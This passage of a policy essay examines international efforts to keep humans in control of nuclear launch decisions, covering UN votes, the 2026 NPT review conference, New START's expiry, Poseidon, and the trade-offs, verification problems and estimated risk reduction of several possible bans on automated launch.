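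France, Britain and the United States opposed the resolution even though they had already promised something similar. The United States explained its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general by saying that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. It had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. It may have had the same objection to the nuclear resolution. The nuclear resolution also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on nuclear deterrence would be reluctant to endorse.

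The companion resolution passed by 167 to 5, and Britain and France did not vote against it. They seem to have been willing to discuss military AI at the UN but unwilling to accept the text on nuclear command.

India has accepted the principle too. In October 2026 its representative, Manish Tewari, told a UN disarmament debate that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the American and Chinese statement, this wording does not specify when the humans must decide or what they must know.

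Negotiations on autonomous weapons have made little progress either. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that countries at a week-long UN conference in November 2026 agreed to continue discussions for two years. About 100 countries wanted rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so any resulting treaty might not cover nuclear launch systems.

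### Russia and the 2026 review conference

An early draft of the final document for the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) called for human control of nuclear weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea supported some version of this language, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). Cambodia stressed that the decision to use a nuclear weapon could not be delegated to an automated system. Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary, and the drafters removed it.

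InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the language. South Asia Monitor's *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe* reports that only a general statement remained, calling for talks on the risks of emerging technologies to continue.

The conference did not adopt even that statement. On 22 May its president, Do Hung Viet, announced that the members could not agree on the document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure to several disputes, chiefly one between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme. It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*), and the next is due in 2031. The wording on human control did not prevent agreement, because Russia had already had it removed.

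Russia's other actions fit the same pattern. It voted against resolution 80/23, and its UN envoy saw no reason for further restrictions on military AI, according to the regional news outlet 72news. In November 2026 a UN committee approved Russia's own resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The newspaper Vedomosti reports that the text explicitly excludes military uses.

None of this shows that Russia wants a machine to make launch decisions. Russian officials may believe that Perimeter's duty officers already satisfy a requirement for human control, but they may not want other governments to ask how the system works. They may also want to keep the option of automating it further. Resolution 80/23 notes the public commitments by China, the United States, France and Britain, but none by Russia.

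### New START's expiry and Poseidon

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. A working paper for the NPT conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), warns that this left no binding, verifiable agreement between nuclear-weapon states on the size or deployment of their arsenals.

New START's expiry changed little for Poseidon. The treaty limited ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles, heavy bombers and the warheads assigned to them. Poseidon is a nuclear torpedo, which the limits did not cover, so Russia could have built any number of them while the treaty was in force. Russia has offered to observe the old limits for another year, as Flatoff and Kimball report, but that would not restrict Poseidon.

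The United States lost a procedure under New START that let either country ask a joint commission to consider a new kind of strategic weapon. Washington could have used it to propose counting Poseidon under the treaty, but Russia would have had to agree, and it had suspended its participation in 2023. Any limit on Poseidon now needs a new agreement.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which Russia has joined, might apply to the rumoured version that waits on the ocean floor. The treaty bans placing nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Russia could argue that a vehicle able to leave under its own power is more like a submarine resting on the bottom than a weapon fixed in place.

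### Testing four possible bans

A new treaty could prohibit automated launch decisions, retaliation without a fresh order from the leadership, AI in attack assessment, or uncrewed nuclear delivery vehicles. The table shows how each ban would apply to the main systems. Its entries for Perimeter are based on how most insiders described the system. Its entries for North Korea are based on the assumption that officers with a prepared order would carry out the "automatic" strike that the country's law threatens if its command system is in danger.

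| Ban | Perimeter | American automatic mode | North Korea's 2022 law | Poseidon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine may decide to launch | Allowed, because duty officers decide | Disputed; allowed if the president's preset choice counts as the decision | Allowed | Allowed if a person orders the launch |
| No retaliation without a fresh leadership order | Banned | Banned | Banned, unless Kim gives a new order | Allowed if leaders order the launch |
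| No AI in attack assessment | Allowed, as far as anyone knows | Banned, along with manual mode | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| No uncrewed nuclear delivery vehicles | Allowed, unless the ban includes missiles | Allowed, unless the ban includes missiles | Allowed, unless the ban includes missiles | Banned |

A ban on automated launch decisions would be the easiest to accept, because it would clearly prohibit only fully automatic systems. If Korobushin was right that the Soviet Union deployed a version of Perimeter that needed no one to push a button, the ban would cover that version.

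Requiring a fresh leadership order would prohibit much more, including Britain's letters of last resort and any advance authority that American commanders still have. Governments that rely on these arrangements would probably refuse to sign. The rule could also make decapitation more attractive, because a country that obeyed it could not retaliate once its leaders were dead. In the earlier example of a country vulnerable to decapitation, an attacker would face a 36 percent chance of retaliation. Negotiators could reduce this problem by letting a surviving successor give the order, but the country would still need to keep a successor alive and in contact with its forces.

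A ban on AI in attack assessment would address the danger of AI misreading sensor data, but ordinary computers can also make errors. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from test data and a faulty chip. The ban might block software that could help officers recognize a false alarm.

A prohibition would also be very hard to define. Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other military networks feed information into them. An analyst might use a language model to summarize a rival's troop movements without knowing that the summary would later influence a nuclear decision. Shanahan recommends that national security leaders require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would let a president discount doubtful information without giving up every useful program.

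Taken literally, a ban on uncrewed delivery vehicles would prohibit every nuclear missile. Negotiators would have to distinguish Poseidon from an ICBM or an ordinary cruise missile, which also steers itself. They could ban nuclear-powered weapons, which would cover Poseidon and Burevestnik, or weapons that travel for more than a few hours without a means of recall. Either rule could reduce the danger of accidents at sea or in the air, but a country could still build a dead hand using ordinary missiles.

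### What "human in the loop" leaves open

A general requirement for a human in the loop might permit two of the arrangements it seems designed to prevent. Russia could claim that the officers in Perimeter's bunker meet the requirement, even though they have few ways to check the machinery's readings independently.

Lowther and McGiffin already make a similar claim for their automatic mode, because the president would have chosen the responses in peacetime. Under this interpretation, a human could be "in the loop" by choosing a response years before the attack, even if no one makes a decision when the missiles launch.

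A stricter rule could require that someone decide after the attack has begun, about that particular attack, and that this person be free to refuse and have information from outside the automated system. Automatic mode would fail because the president decides before the attack begins. Perimeter's officers would decide after it had begun but might have no outside information. A British submarine commander could meet all the conditions, since he can spend days listening to different radio stations before opening his letter.

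The conditions would still not guarantee a good decision. An officer with an independent radar display can trust the first alarm and never check the display, just as the pilots in the engine-fire experiment did not check their other instruments. A rule can require a government to provide a second source and train officers to use it, but cannot ensure that the officers will use it.

### Checking compliance

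Inspectors under New START could count missiles and check the count against official declarations. An automated launch system would be much harder to find, because it might differ from an ordinary one only in its software or the position of a switch. A country could show inspectors a version that waits for human approval and install another after they leave.

Few governments would allow inspection of their code, for fear of exposing its weaknesses. Schwartz and Horowitz think compliance with a ban would be extremely difficult, "if not impossible", to verify.

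Some signs of a dead hand would be visible from outside the country. A system that waits for explosions needs sensors across the country and a way to send launch orders after an attack. Spies might learn about either, and engineers who worked on the system might defect. But the record is discouraging, since American intelligence missed the significance of the 1984 Perimeter test.

Governments could try partial checks, such as inviting foreign officers to watch launch exercises or installing a physical barrier that a person has to remove before a computer can reach the missiles. An inspector could examine the barrier without seeing the code behind it. This would provide some evidence about the equipment on display, but it would not reveal a second connection hidden elsewhere.

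A ban on Poseidon would be far easier to verify, because satellites can photograph such a large vehicle and the special submarines that carry it. A seabed version would be harder to monitor once in place, but the ships that put it there would still be visible.

### Bluffs, stigma and punishment

Schwartz and Horowitz still think a ban is worth having, because a government that had formally promised not to automate nuclear launch would face worse consequences if other countries caught it doing so. They want a binding agreement that includes nuclear powers beyond the United States and China, and suggest that the Trump administration could present one as a success.

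The ban would probably work better against open threats than against secret systems. To frighten NATO with an automated launch system, Russia would have to announce it, which would mean admitting that it had broken the treaty. Even a bluff would require the same admission. A government that wanted a dead hand only to reassure its own leaders could keep the system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, and might never be penalized.

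A ban could also stigmatize automated launch, even without proof of a particular violation. Resolution 80/23 received 118 votes in favor, so many governments would probably support such a norm. Its effect on the countries that matter most is doubtful, since North Korea openly declared its automatic strike policy in 2022, and both North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution.

Domestic law could make a violation harder to carry out. Schwartz and Horowitz want each signatory to write the international ban into its own law. In the United States, that would give officials a legal reason to refuse to take part and Congress a reason to investigate. A domestic ban would provide little protection in North Korea, where the law calls for an automatic strike and Kim controls the institutions that could change that law.

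Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that governments announce in advance that they will impose economic sanctions on any country their intelligence agencies find building such a system. The threat would be weaker against countries already under heavy sanctions, and the evidence would often be uncertain.

Suppose 5 percent of the countries under suspicion have an automated system, and intelligence agencies identify 60 percent of those systems but also wrongly accuse 10 percent of the countries without one. In 1,000 cases, they would make 30 correct accusations and 95 false ones, so only 24 percent of the accusations would be right. Governments would need much better evidence before imposing severe sanctions. They could begin with private questions or a request for inspections, which would do less harm if the suspicion was wrong.

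False accusations matter because believing that a rival has automated its weapons can be dangerous even if the belief is wrong. Shanahan warns that the perception of reduced human oversight could destabilize relations between nuclear powers. A clear public promise may reassure a rival a little even if nobody can verify it, especially if it is written into domestic law and officers' training. It will reassure less if the same government votes against similar promises at the UN.

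### Would leaders ever give up control?

One objection to a ban is that it is unnecessary because leaders would never let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz accept much of this. They expect most leaders to avoid automation because of the risk of malfunctions and hacking.

But leaders have given some control to subordinates when they feared that an attack would leave them unable to respond, as Eisenhower did with his commanders and the Soviet Union did with Perimeter's duty officers. If Surikov's account is accurate, the Soviet Union avoided a fully automatic system partly because Marshal Akhromeev rejected a design that two other officials had approved.

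An autocrat may also see a machine as a way to keep control, because delegating launch authority to a general gives the general power while the autocrat is still alive. Using a machine avoids giving a general power that he could use in a coup, although the people who maintain the machine could still join one.

The objection is therefore a reason to expect few dead hands, but it doesn't prove that there will be none. It also weakens the case against signing a ban, because a government that is certain it will never automate its launch decision loses little by promising not to, apart from the ability to bluff and the time it spends negotiating. The remaining danger is that other countries might relax because of a promise they cannot check.

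### How much risk a ban might remove

The benefit of a ban depends on how likely a country is to deploy an automatic system, how much the ban reduces that likelihood, and how dangerous the system would be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that some country has a fully automatic dead hand in service, and a ban would cut that chance by a fifth. Suppose also that such a system would add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of nuclear war, after allowing for any attacks it deters. The reduction in risk is then

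0.05 × 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.00005

or one chance in 20,000 each year. Over 50 years, the ban would remove about one chance in 400. If the war would kill 100 million people, the expected benefit is 5,000 lives a year. That would justify a good deal of diplomacy, even though the treaty would most likely make no visible difference in any given decade.

All three inputs are guesses. The next table changes them one at a time while keeping the others at their original values.

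| Input | Original value | Low value and resulting gain | High value and resulting gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a system is in service | 5% | 1%: 1 in 100,000 | 20%: 1 in 5,000 |
| Reduction from the ban | One fifth | One twentieth: 1 in 80,000 | One half: 1 in 8,000 |
| Added yearly risk if a system is in service | 0.5% | 0.001%: 1 in 10 million | 5%: 1 in 2,000 |

Doubling any input would double the gain, but the added risk from the system is by far the most uncertain input. Its high value is 5,000 times its low value, mainly because the danger depends on what triggers the launch.

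At the 1979–80 rate of serious false alarms, a warning-triggered system active for two weeks a year would face about 0.09 such false alarms a year. A yearly risk of 0.5 percent means it would respond wrongly to about one in 18 of them, and the high value of 5 percent means more than half, which is possible if it relied on a single faulty source.

The low value is for a system triggered by explosions. If the system is active for two weeks a year, the previous estimate for accidental and terrorist explosions implies about two mistaken launches per million calendar years. The value in the table is roughly five times higher to allow for hacking and faulty sensors, but that margin could still be too small.

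A narrow ban on launching automatically in response to a missile warning could therefore provide most of the benefit. Suppose a future dead hand is equally likely to be designed to respond to warnings or to explosions, and the yearly risk is 0.5 percent for the first design and 0.001 percent for the second. The warning-triggered design would then account for about 99.8 percent of the total risk. Russia might also find this ban easier to accept, because it would not affect Perimeter as most insiders described it.

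A broader ban could increase the risk of a mistaken launch. A leader with an explosion-triggered system may feel able to wait out a doubtful warning. Suppose the system has a 0.001 percent chance each year of causing a mistaken launch, while a leader without it would have a 0.05 percent chance of launching by mistake. Removing the system would then make a mistaken launch about 50 times more likely. This calming effect, which Yarynich and others attributed to Perimeter, is speculative, but negotiators should consider what a country would do instead of automating.

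### Comparing a ban with stronger second-strike forces

Schwartz and Horowitz consider stronger second-strike forces the surest protection. Such forces could reduce both the temptation to automate and the danger that people will launch on a doubtful warning.

If stronger forces halved the 5 percent chance of deployment, and deployment added the same 0.5 percent risk, they would remove a yearly risk of one in 8,000. If there were also a 0.05 percent yearly chance of people launching by mistake, and stronger forces cut that by a fifth, they would remove a further risk of one in 10,000. The total reduction would be about one in 4,400, four and a half times the gain from a ban that cut the chance of deployment by a fifth.

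This advantage depends on countries automating mainly because they fear decapitation, not because they want to coerce others. Stronger forces are also expensive, and a rival may see new missiles or submarines as preparation for an attack. Communications equipment and protected command posts would usually look less threatening than more warheads, and would still make it more likely that a living person could order retaliation.

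North Korea has the strongest motive to build an automatic retaliation system, and it may be the hardest country to reassure. Making its second strike more secure could reduce its interest in such a system, but would also make the missiles aimed at South Korea harder to destroy. South Korea could instead promise not to attack Kim or his command system unless the North attacked first. North Korea would have little reason to trust that promise in a crisis, and South Korea would give up a threat that it believes helps deter Kim.

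A ban would be much cheaper, and governments can pursue it while improving their own command systems. Neither measure would prevent a leader from suddenly claiming that his weapons were under automatic control. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore want NATO to use war games to plan its response to such a threat. They think the right response would depend on how strong the intelligence was and how much the alliance valued the territory under threat.
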